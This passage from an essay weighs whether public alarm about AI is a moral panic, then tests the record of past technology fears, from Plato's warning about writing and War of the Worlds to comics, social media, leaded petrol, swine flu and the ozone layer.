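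Matias points out that oil and chemical companies used the slowness of science to deflect responsibility, and says technology executives have done much the same. This seems to contradict Luccioni and LaCroix, who describe companies that exaggerate the danger of their own products. Both can be right if the companies talk freely about future catastrophes but say much less about harm to present users. Warning about superintelligence does a company little harm today, whereas admitting that a chatbot contributed to a customer's death could lose OpenAI one of the lawsuits it now faces. It is reasonable to give more weight to warnings that could hurt the company making them.

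Luccioni and LaCroix also claim that protest against AI can help the companies by treating "AI" as one powerful being. At the demonstrations they describe, posters showed killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use, as if these were all the same thing. A poster of a killer robot may well flatter the industry, but it is much harder to see how companies benefit when a city forbids them to build a data centre.

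### The five criteria in 2025 and 2026

Reactions to AI clearly meet the moral panic criteria of concern and hostility. They meet the consensus criterion only on narrower questions, and the volatility criterion only in part. Whether they are disproportionate depends on the fear in question, and nobody has shown that the fear of extinction is disproportionate.

The best evidence of *concern* comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which has asked for several years whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In 2025 half of American adults were more concerned than excited, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. The question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so it can't show the intense worry that Orben's definition of a technology panic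 requires. At least some people do seem to feel strongly, since students have booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, and Luccioni and LaCroix report protests in India, Britain and France.

They also say that recent polls show that most Americans oppose building more data centres. They don't give the wording of the questions, which matters because people often object to a building near their home that they would accept somewhere else.

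*Hostility* has occasionally led to attacks on buildings. Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and others vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, and left the words "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. The owners of data centres are unusual folk devils, though, because they are rich and can defend themselves, unlike the teenagers Cohen studied.

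People suspected of using AI fit the theory's idea of a folk devil much better. Writers have lost book deals, places on prize lists and jobs over such suspicions, and Luccioni and LaCroix say these losses have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors. Early studies of detection software found it biased against people writing in a second language. This evidence casts some doubt on Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that the AI panic has no human folk devil. Goode finds a moral panic hard to imagine without one, and here people with little power have been blamed.

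There is no general *consensus* about AI. Executives promise cures for every disease, while well-known scientists warn of extinction. When Pew surveyed AI experts and the public in 2024, 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of American adults. This is far from Cohen's case, in which the respectable people all agreed. Garland thinks such agreement has become rare since the 1960s, as more people have become able to answer back, and that many supposed panics now look more like a culture war between opposed groups.

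Agreement is greater on some issues and within some groups. Luccioni and LaCroix describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the American elections of November 2026. They also cite a study from the same year in which 99% of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it. Goode and Ben-Yehuda say that panics usually take hold in particular parts of society and leave others bewildered. Artists easily meet that looser standard of agreement.

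*Disproportion* has to be judged separately for each fear. Luccioni and LaCroix say research has often found early fears about AI companions to be exaggerated, and that inaccurate figures for AI's environmental impact keep circulating because companies disclose so little. Both are signs of exaggeration. But some of the local anger is about measurable pollution. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied on many gas turbines to power its Colossus 1 data centre, and neighbours protested and took legal action.

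The official response doesn't look like a panic either. San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted the construction of data centres. Since August 2026 the European Union has required AI providers to mark the content their systems generate. Canada's proposed AI law failed, partly because it didn't define the systems it would govern. These ordinary regulatory measures are far milder than the suspension of constitutional rights on Goode's list of clues. Luccioni and LaCroix, who believe there is a panic, complain that governments do far too little to hold AI companies to account.

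Evidence gathered over time has helped most in judging *volatility*, the criterion that concern rises suddenly and then subsides. The share of Americans telling Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A one-year jump of that size fits the theory. But the share was still 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, so concern had hardly subsided. It may yet do so, since some panics last for years, but the figures would look much the same if people had simply formed a lasting opinion.

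## What followed earlier fears about media and everyday inventions

Fear of a technology can fade whether or not it was justified, so learning from the old cases requires comparing what people predicted with what happened. Lists of panics seldom include this comparison. Some of the fears mocked in these lists were partly correct, and a few of the best stories are legends.

### From writing to the electric light

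The oldest case on most lists of such fears comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC. Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers writing to an Egyptian king as an aid to memory. The king replies that writing will weaken memory, because people who can look things up will stop exercising theirs, and that it will make people seem wise without understanding much. Socrates offers no evidence beyond the story, but the prediction about memory was largely right. Professional reciters in his day knew long stretches of Homer by heart, and hardly any educated person can do that now. The prediction about false wisdom is harder to check.

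In December 1675 Charles II issued a proclamation closing England's coffee houses, on the grounds that idle and disaffected people met there and spread false reports about his government. The protests were so strong that he withdrew it in January, before it took effect. People did use coffee houses to read the news and criticize his ministers, but it is much less clear that the coffee houses caused any upheaval. Charles's brother James lost the throne in 1688 because leading politicians turned against him and a Dutch army landed. In July 1789, two days before the fall of the Bastille, Camille Desmoulins did call a Paris crowd to arms outside a café, but hungry and angry Parisians would presumably have gathered somewhere else if there had been no cafés.

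The charges against novels were vaguer. Orben notes that 18th-century critics linked them to reading addiction, reckless risk-taking and immorality, and the Pessimists Archive records a fear that they would give housewives dangerous ideas. The most serious charge was against Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself. Leipzig banned the book for fear that readers would copy him. The evidence was a handful of reported cases, and nobody knows how many the novel caused. But the worry wasn't foolish. In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides in the United States rose after newspapers put a suicide on the front page, and he named this the Werther effect.

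Of two early fears about the bicycle, only one came true. Arthur Shadwell, a British doctor, claimed in 1897 to have coined the phrase "bicycle face" for the strained look he had noticed on cyclists, which he attributed to the effort of balancing. He relied only on his own impressions, and no lasting disfigurement ever appeared. Other critics worried that bicycles would let young women go about without a chaperone. They did, and Susan B. Anthony, who campaigned for women's votes, was delighted, saying in 1896 that the bicycle had done more to emancipate women than anything else in the world.

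Thomas Edison's campaign against alternating current differs from these cases because he sold a rival product. His company supplied direct current, while George Westinghouse's supplied alternating current, which could travel much further at high voltage. From 1888 Edison and his allies warned that Westinghouse's system would kill people. Harold Brown, an engineer helped by Edison's laboratory, electrocuted dogs in front of an audience to demonstrate the danger.

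Edison was right that alternating current was dangerous. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of wires above a New York street while a lunchtime crowd watched, and within months the city was cutting down unsafe lines. But Edison, who also had commercial motives, wanted to prohibit alternating current altogether, which proved unnecessary. Engineers insulated the wires, buried many of them and learned to handle high voltages, and alternating current went on to supply most of the world.

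### Radio and television

Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940, according to Orben. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America complained that "no locks will keep this intruder out". Mary Preston's 1941 study found more than half of the children severely addicted to crime dramas, which gave this worry some scientific support. According to a passage quoted by Future, a site run by a16z, the average young addict listened from about four in the afternoon until bedtime.

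Preston reported that children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health. She took this as evidence that the dramas harmed them. But her comparison couldn't rule out that children who already slept badly listened because they were awake late, or that anxious children listened for company. Concern about radio has since practically disappeared, and nobody has found lasting damage in the generation that grew up with it. Orben thinks many parents today would be pleased if their children swapped their phones for radio plays.

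Researchers studied television far more but settled little. An American task force called violence on television a major contributory factor in the country's violent behaviour, although a large earlier study had found that television did not make children more aggressive. In 1989 an editorial in *Pediatrics* urged professionals not to play down television's effects just because the research lacked straightforward statistical proof. That is reasonable advice for a parent deciding what to switch off, but it also means that inconclusive research could never have ended the worry.

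### Two famous stories checked

On 30 October 1938 Orson Welles broadcast a radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, told partly as news bulletins about a Martian invasion. The next day's New York Times ran the headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact". The BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* collects this and other headlines like it. People came to cite the episode as the standard proof that a new medium could cause nationwide panic.

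The story that Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast caused mass panic has two main sources, both weak. One is newspaper coverage, which relied on wire-service roundups of scattered incidents. Campbell (2010), a historian of media myths, points out that a real mass panic would have caused many deaths and serious injuries, yet the same newspapers attributed no deaths to the broadcast. Reporters at one Long Island paper telephoned 50 people that night. Only four had the play on, and none of them were upset, according to the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*. Snopes reports that a national ratings survey found only 2% of respondents were listening to Welles.

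The other source is *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), a study published under the name of the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril. He estimated that six million people heard the play and that perhaps 1.2 million of them were frightened or disturbed. Even if he was right, about four in five listeners were neither frightened nor disturbed.

Cantril was probably wrong. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) uses archives to reconstruct how his study came about. Herta Herzog conducted its in-depth interviews with frightened listeners, but the book barely acknowledged her contribution. The radio research project was also short of results and needed its grant renewed, so a nationwide panic was a convenient subject. According to The Daily Beast, the historian Brad Schwartz goes further, saying that Cantril deliberately oversampled frightened people and ignored survey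 data from listeners who knew the play was fiction.

The sceptical evidence has weaknesses too. According to Poynter, Frank Stanton of CBS, which broadcast the play, later recalled that most people never heard it and that those who did took it as a prank. But Pooley and Socolow also quote him saying that he expected people to accuse CBS of stirring up the population, so he had reason to welcome evidence that few had been frightened. The letters sent to Welles's company after the broadcast are more persuasive. The University of Michigan Library's *War of the Worlds Fan Mail* preserves 1,349 of them, and Schwartz told Michigan Public (2015) that only a small percentage came from people who had been genuinely scared. Letters to Welles presumably over-represent his admirers, though, and more than 600 other people wrote to the federal regulator.

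Some listeners were certainly terrified, but the mass panic is mostly legend. Pooley and Socolow have argued that newspapers exaggerated it to discredit a rival medium, but Schwartz doubts this because newspaper circulation was rising along with radio's popularity. Either way, people who retell the story as an example of public hysteria are repeating an exaggerated alarm about radio.

The evidence that doctors warned against railway speed is even weaker. In the usual story, a Bavarian medical board declared in the 1830s that rapid motion would give passengers a brain disease and that a high fence should protect people watching from beside the track. The known versions date from decades after Germany's first steam railway opened in 1835, and historians who looked for the board's report have never found it. People also often quote the science writer Dionysius Lardner as saying that passengers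 at high speed would be unable to breathe. That quotation circulates without a reliable source, although he does seem to have worried about runaway trains in tunnels.

Victorian doctors had sensible concerns about railways, including the injuries people suffered in collisions. People still repeat the legend because it is funnier, and it makes past experts look sillier than they were.

### Comic books

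*The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022) reports that by 1954 American publishers were selling about 1.2 billion comic books a year, mostly to children. About a quarter were crime or horror titles. Youth crime was rising, and the New York psychiatrist Fredric Wertham became the best-known person to link it to comics.

Wertham was a serious psychiatrist. He opened a clinic in Harlem for people with little access to mental health care, and his research on the harm done by racial segregation reportedly helped persuade the courts to end it, as Hall and Friedman (2020) recount in *Comic Books, Dr. Wertham, and the Villains of Forensic Psychiatry*. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (Wertham, 1954), he argued that comics gave children ideas for crimes and showed them how to commit them. He thought normal children were the most at risk. He told a Senate subcommittee that Superman comics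 gave children a "sadistic joy" in seeing others punished, and that Hitler was "a beginner" compared with the comics industry, which got to children younger. Another psychiatrist, Lauretta Bender, testified that she had made Superman capes with her young patients and had seen nothing worse than bumps.

Wertham's evidence consisted mainly of stories about troubled children he had treated. The sociologist Frederic Thrasher had already objected in 1949 that these were selected, extreme cases. Wertham replied that he had studied thousands of children and used control groups, but he never published the figures. A more basic problem was that over 90% of American children read comics, according to market surveys, so nearly every young offender would have read them even if comics had no effect. Stan Lee, who later ran Marvel Comics, said he asked Wertham whether milk should be banned, since most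 children who drank it also read comics.

The worst problem came to light only after Wertham's papers opened to researchers in 2010. Tilley (2012), in *Seducing the Innocent*, compared Wertham's case notes with his book and found that he had altered what the children said. The University of Illinois' *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.'d comic book industry* gives several examples. Wertham described a 13-year-old, who had sexually abused another boy, as a special devotee of Batman. The notes show that the 13-year-old preferred Superman and war comics, and that the other boy had previously assaulted him. Wertham attributed the words of a 15-year-old called Carlisle to what seem to be five different boys, and left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from films. He blamed comics for the truancy of a girl called Dorothy without mentioning that he had never met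 her, or that she was in a gang, had run away from home and could barely read.

Most of these changes remove other explanations, so they are hard to excuse as careless editing. Tilley says in an account for Boing Boing (2013) that some of his evidence was unaltered. Her discovery discredits his case but doesn't prove that comics were harmless. Thrasher had similarly said that nobody had produced acceptable evidence either way. The best guess is still that the alarm was false, since youth crime outlasted the horror comics.

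Popular accounts often get the aftermath slightly wrong as well. The senators did not accept all of Wertham's claims. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) reported that most experts thought comics unlikely to make a well-adjusted child delinquent, and it proposed no censorship. It still concluded that the country should not take the "calculated risk" of selling crime and horror comics to children. The National Archives' *Congress Investigates* calls Wertham's book a bestseller, but Hall and Friedman put its sales at roughly 16,000 copies in six months and date its publication to three days before the hearings began. The book can't have done much to prompt the hearings, though the articles Wertham had been publishing since 1948 may have.

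The alarm over comics caused harm. Frightened publishers adopted a code in October 1954 that banned vampires, werewolves and disrespect for the police. Hastings reports that by the end of December, the code's administrator had demanded changes to 5,656 drawings, many of them to make women less curvy. Horror comics vanished, several publishers closed, and artists struggled to find work. Connecticut made it illegal to sell crime and horror comics to anyone under 18. Wertham, who had wanted limits on sales to younger children rather than outright censorship, was not entirely satisfied. The last publishers using the code dropped it in 2011.

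### Video games

The sequence began again in 1993, when American senators held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*. The industry again policed itself, this time with age ratings. The fear grew after the Columbine school massacre of 1999, because the killers had played the shooting game *Doom*. Yet arrests of young Americans for violent crime fell by more than half between the mid-1990s and the late 2010s, while games became more realistic and far more popular.

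That decline makes it very unlikely that games cause much violent crime, but it can't rule out a weaker effect. In 2020 the American Psychological Association said that research did not justify blaming violence on games, but that there was a small, reliable link between games and milder behaviour such as yelling and pushing. Researchers still disagree about whether games cause that behaviour. The fear of addiction has proved somewhat better founded. In 2019 the World Health Organization added "gaming disorder" to its list of diseases, for the small minority of players who can't stop even when playing is seriously harming the rest of their lives.

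### Social media

Also in 2019, Orben and the psychologist Andrew Przybylski published the figures that sceptics of the social media scare cite most. They used surveys of over 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Researchers can defensibly choose different survey questions to measure well-being and allow for different background factors, so a single analysis may give an unusual result. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran thousands of analyses and looked at the full range of results. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Future repeats a comparison from *Scientific American*, that eating potatoes had nearly as strong a link with well-being as technology use did, and that wearing glasses had a more negative one.

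It also repeats the magazine's claim that technology moves young people "less than half a percent" away from feeling well. This is a misreading of the number. The 0.4% is the share of the differences in well-being between adolescents that technology use accounts for, and that share can be small even if technology has a large effect on a few of them. Suppose one teenager in ten uses social media very heavily, and 20% of these heavy users are depressed, compared with 10% of everyone else. Heavy use would then double the risk but explain slightly less than 1% of the variation in who is depressed.

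The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* blames phones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health, makes a related complaint about the sceptics. *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), After Babel's summary of the case made by Haidt and his colleagues, says that many studies dilute the effect by combining social media with things like email, or teenage girls with adults. It gives more weight to a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, in which those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. Among girls the ratio was 2.65. The two camps' numbers are therefore fairly compatible, and their disagreement is about whether heavy use causes the depression.

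In a review of Haidt's book for *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers argued that troubled teenagers may turn to social media more than others do. Studies that follow adolescents over time could help show which comes first, and After Babel cites several in which heavy use came before the symptoms. It concedes that in some of them poor mental health also predicted later use.

Experiments give better evidence about causes. A 2025 review by Burnell and colleagues combined 32 of them and found that people who cut down on social media had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. After Babel calls the improvement substantial, and all the more remarkable because most of the trials lasted only a week or two. A larger trial from the same year, led by the economist Hunt Allcott, found a much smaller effect. It recruited about 35,000 American users and paid some of them to leave Facebook or Instagram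 for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram had a slightly smaller effect.

Neither result applies easily to a 13-year-old. The participants were mostly adults, and they knew they had given something up, which may have led them to report feeling better. On the other hand, a trial in which people's friends stay on the platform could miss most of the benefit of everyone leaving together. Haidt's side responds by citing studies of regions that got fast internet early, where young people's mental health worsened. Those studies cover whole populations, but fast internet brought much more than social media.

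The evidence for some harms doesn't depend on this dispute. According to an internal message from the company behind Snapchat, users were reporting about 10,000 cases of sexual extortion a month. In an Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found Meta liable for misleading people about safety, and a day later a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google liable for addicting and harming a young user. Verdicts don't settle scientific questions, but these make it hard to dismiss the whole scare as unfounded, like the one about bicycle face. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms since December 2025, and studies of that change may show more than another short experiment would.

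### Warnings that came true and the people who didn't mind

In *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), algon33 argues that most of the warnings usually cited as foolish were accurate. Books did make people worse at reciting epic poems, coffee houses sheltered revolutionaries, and looms put textile workers out of work. algon33 also says that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works.

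The essay offers no evidence for these claims, and some of them give the alarmists too much credit. Plenty of people still read difficult books. The essay also counts the panic over the fantasy game *Dungeons & Dragons* as a success for the alarmists because devils and orcs no longer shock anyone. But worried parents feared actual devil worship, which the game did not produce. Almost any prediction will look right if it is loosened afterwards. algon33 admits that the warnings got many details wrong and that the inventions were worth having overall.

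More usefully, the essay explains that these predictions now seem false because the people judging them grew up with the result. Someone who has never heard a neighbour recite a long poem from memory doesn't miss it, and someone who has never lived in a town where small children roamed alone may find the idea alarming. algon33 suspects that our ancestors would think our lives impoverished in ways we hardly notice.

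People can stop worrying about a prediction because it was false, or because it came true and they accepted the result. They accept such results for different reasons. With writing, people lost something but got a great deal in return. With the bicycle, opinion changed so much that most people now regard the feared result, young women going where they liked, as one of the best things about it. In other cases people may simply have forgotten what they gave up, which is little reason to think they were right to give it up.

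This limits how far the old cases can reassure anyone about AI. A teacher worries that students who let a chatbot write their essays will never learn to write. Someone who answers her by bringing up Socrates is citing a warning that came true. A more accurate answer would be that later generations won't mind the loss, but she may reasonably mind it now. People may also accept new technologies less readily than they used to. In a poll cited by After Babel, nearly half of the teenagers and young adults asked wished that TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented, though many of them used these platforms for hours a day.

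The table sorts individual predictions because the same invention often prompted both accurate and inaccurate ones. "Partly true" means there was a real danger, but it was smaller than people said or of a different kind. The table leaves out the warning that doctors supposedly gave about railways because there is no good evidence that they gave it.

| Verdict | What people feared | What happened |
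|---|---|---|
| False | Cycling disfigures the face | No lasting effect ever appeared |
| False | Radio dramas addict children and ruin their health | Nobody has found lasting damage |
| False | A radio play can throw a nation into panic | It frightened some listeners; newspapers and a skewed study did the rest |
| False (probably) | Comics turn normal children into criminals | Wertham had altered his evidence, and youth crime outlasted the comics |
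| False | Video games cause a wave of violent crime | Youth violence fell as games spread |
| Partly true | Coffee houses breed sedition | Critics and rebels met there, but the causes of revolt lay elsewhere |
| Partly true | Novels corrupt their readers | No general corruption, though accounts of suicide can prompt imitation |
| Partly true | Alternating current is too deadly to use | It killed people until engineers made it safer |
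| Partly true | Video games are addictive | True of a small minority of players |
| True but accepted | Writing weakens memory | People memorise far less and rarely regret it |
| True but accepted | Bicycles free young women from supervision | They did, and most people came to approve |
| Unresolved | Violence on screen makes children more aggressive | Studies of television conflict; violent games have a small link with mild aggression |
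| Unresolved | Social media makes teenagers depressed | Heavy users are more depressed; how much of this social media causes is disputed |

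## How often warnings of physical harm and catastrophe were false

Warnings about poisons, epidemics and explosions should be easier to check than warnings about what novels do to people's character, because doctors can count the sick and the dead. Yet few people have tried to estimate what share of these warnings were false. The best-known attempt is less decisive than it looks, and it covers only hazards that critics accused governments of regulating needlessly.

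In 2001 the European Environment Agency published 14 histories of hazards, such as asbestos, for which nobody had acted on early warnings in time. The editors had also asked industry for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. The second volume in the series, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), includes a chapter on false alarms meant to fill this gap.

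### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The chapter draws on a search reported earlier in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) describes the method. The researchers searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 hazards that somebody had called a needless fear. Most came from four works, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, whose title suggests that the council chose cases it already considered unfounded.

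They counted a case as a *regulatory false positive* if it met two conditions. First, regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example by banning a product or requiring a label. Second, later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. For this evidence they relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national ones, and on journal articles where there was no official review. Only 4 of the 88 cases met both conditions.

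| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, if one ignores the waste |
| Reducing one risk raises another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
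| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

American regulators required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a mechanism that doesn't matter in humans. They also approved no new uses of food irradiation for years, although the evidence eventually showed that irradiated food was safe to eat. The other two false positives didn't involve new technology. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more corn in case a fungus ruined the harvest again, and in 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

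In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply in the same journal, Cox (2007) calls the idea of such a count excellent but rejects how Hansen and colleagues did it. He argues that they labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" without any demonstrated harm, and that in some cases they treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a measurement, or a statistical association as proof of cause. They could therefore have missed false positives.

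His criticism seems largely fair. The list counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, for instance, though food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. Even if all 28 "real" risks were real, the share of false alarms among the 64 cases classed as real, unresolved or false could be anywhere from 6% to 56%, depending on how the 32 unresolved cases turn out. There is newer evidence on at least one of the unresolved cases, as a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

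Even a perfect sorting of these 88 cases couldn't show how often public fears are false, because the cases are accusations of needless regulation, mostly about chemicals, food and medicine. Bicycle face couldn't have made the list, because nobody regulated bicycles to prevent it. The MMR scare doesn't qualify either. The claim was false and led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but no health authority acted on it. The count also doesn't support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, because nobody has counted missed warnings in the same way. The agency chose its missed warnings on the advice of its editors and scientific advisers.

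The study is more damaging to people who compile lists of false alarms. The critics had offered these 88 cases as their best examples, but their lists included real dangers such as lung cancer from second-hand smoke, the industrial chemicals called PCBs, and the destruction of the ozone layer.

A smaller count looks at public controversies, which are more relevant to the track-record argument. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur assessed 31 health scares about technology from 1948 to 1971, collected by an earlier researcher. With a generation's hindsight, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Valid warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners. The amount of press hype was unrelated to whether a warning was true. The sample is small, covers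 one country and one period, and also depends on Mazur's own judgement, but it gives no support to the idea that nearly all alarms are false.

### Leaded petrol, a missed warning

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's laboratory at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets, and the Surgeon General asked the company whether it had considered the danger. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* quotes Midgley's answer that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded petrol went on sale a few months later.

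In October 1924, men who made tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died within a week. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline (Kovarik 2005, *ETHYL*). Thomas Midgley, who had helped develop the additive, poured a liquid over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the workers for not following instructions.

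At a Public Health Service conference in May 1925, the industry argued that the additive was too dilute to endanger drivers, and one executive called it an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, said that a factory might control conditions on its own premises, but nobody could do that for the whole country. The companies also claimed that there was no substitute, but Midgley himself had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a blend containing 30% alcohol and had praised it.

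The company suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and said that research must continue. The government never funded that research, and for about 40 years the companies paid for it instead. Their leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that lead was a natural and harmless part of the body because he found it even in people who didn't work with it. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson pointed out that those people had been exposed to lead too. He and his colleagues calculated that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

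Until then, the warnings about leaded petrol would have looked like a false alarm. Henderson had told reporters that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania among people nearby, and nothing like that had happened. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop calling the fuel dangerous. So a warning can include some silly details and look refuted for decades, yet still be right about the main danger.

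Lead was phased out of petrol partly because it ruins catalytic converters, which General Motors announced in 1970 it would fit to its cars. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency also ordered a gradual reduction to protect health, which the manufacturers fought in court and lost. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. By 2000 the average child's level was about a seventh of what it had been in 1976, partly because lead had also been removed from food cans and new house paint. Needleman is not a neutral historian of these events, since his own 1979 study linked lead in children's milk teeth to lower IQ, but other researchers have since found the same effect at even lower levels.

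Kovarik dates the end of leaded petrol in the United States to 1986, when it contained very little lead, while Needleman and Gee date the complete phase-out to 1995. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after Henderson's prediction.

### Swine flu, a false alarm

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died after a forced march. The virus was similar to the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. Its arrival also fitted theories of the time. Some scientists thought big epidemics came every eleven years, and the last had been in 1968. Others thought deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years. As far as anyone knew, no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic following.

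Officials at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) mostly compared the threat with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. But a member of the health secretary's staff brought up the 1918 pandemic in a memo to the White House, and no president would want to have done nothing if another like it came. Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. He later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

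The comparison with 1918 rested on one important similarity, in the proteins the immune system uses to recognise the virus, but this didn't show how dangerous the new strain was. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and the other two had none. One member of the CDC's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Hansen and Tickner report that the committee never properly discussed this, apparently because the CDC's director thought distribution would then take too long.

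When the government suspended the programme in December, about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the CDC had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disease, including six deaths. Later totals were 500 cases and 30 deaths. The disease struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

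Harvey Fineberg recalls in an interview, *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), that the campaign also damaged trust in public health. He and Neustadt wrote the standard study of the programme, *The Swine Flu Affair*. In its introduction, Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, says that less than two weeks after taking office he had to decide whether to release flu vaccine that officials had withheld because of the link with the syndrome.

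The predicted pandemic was a false alarm rather than a harm that vaccination averted, because the virus didn't spread anywhere that winter, including in countries that hadn't vaccinated anyone against it. That doesn't settle whether Ford made a mistake. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. If the vaccine would have prevented even a tenth of that number of deaths, a pandemic needed to be only about 1% likely for the campaign's expected benefit to exceed the 30 or so deaths it may have caused. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong given what people knew. Starting the injections before the virus had reappeared is harder to excuse, since stockpiling the vaccine would have kept much of the protection and avoided nearly all of the harm.

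### The ozone layer and the year 2000

Midgley went on to help develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators that Molina and Rowland warned about in 1974. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in another reaction, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something else removes it. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and crop damage.

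Manufacturers objected that this theory was untested, which was true at first. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted this hole. Molina and Rowland had expected a slow, modest loss because they did not know that icy clouds over the pole would greatly speed up ozone destruction. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, the same month that research flights over Antarctica gathered the decisive evidence that chlorine was responsible. The treaty at first required countries only to halve CFC production, but later amendments banned it.

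In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues used a computer model to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. They assumed that production of these gases would have kept growing by 3% a year. In the model, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and about two thirds by 2065, when fair-skinned people in Washington would have burned after about five minutes in the summer sun. The 2065 figures may be too pessimistic, because frightened governments would surely have acted before then. But the claim that people averted a serious harm is about as well supported as such claims can be, because scientists measured the chlorine destroying the ozone, and after production stopped they saw the chlorine decline and the hole begin to heal.

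The year-2000 computer bug is much harder to classify. To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so a program might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate an age, a debt or an expiry date. People warned of power cuts, failed banks and grounded aircraft. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing their systems, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

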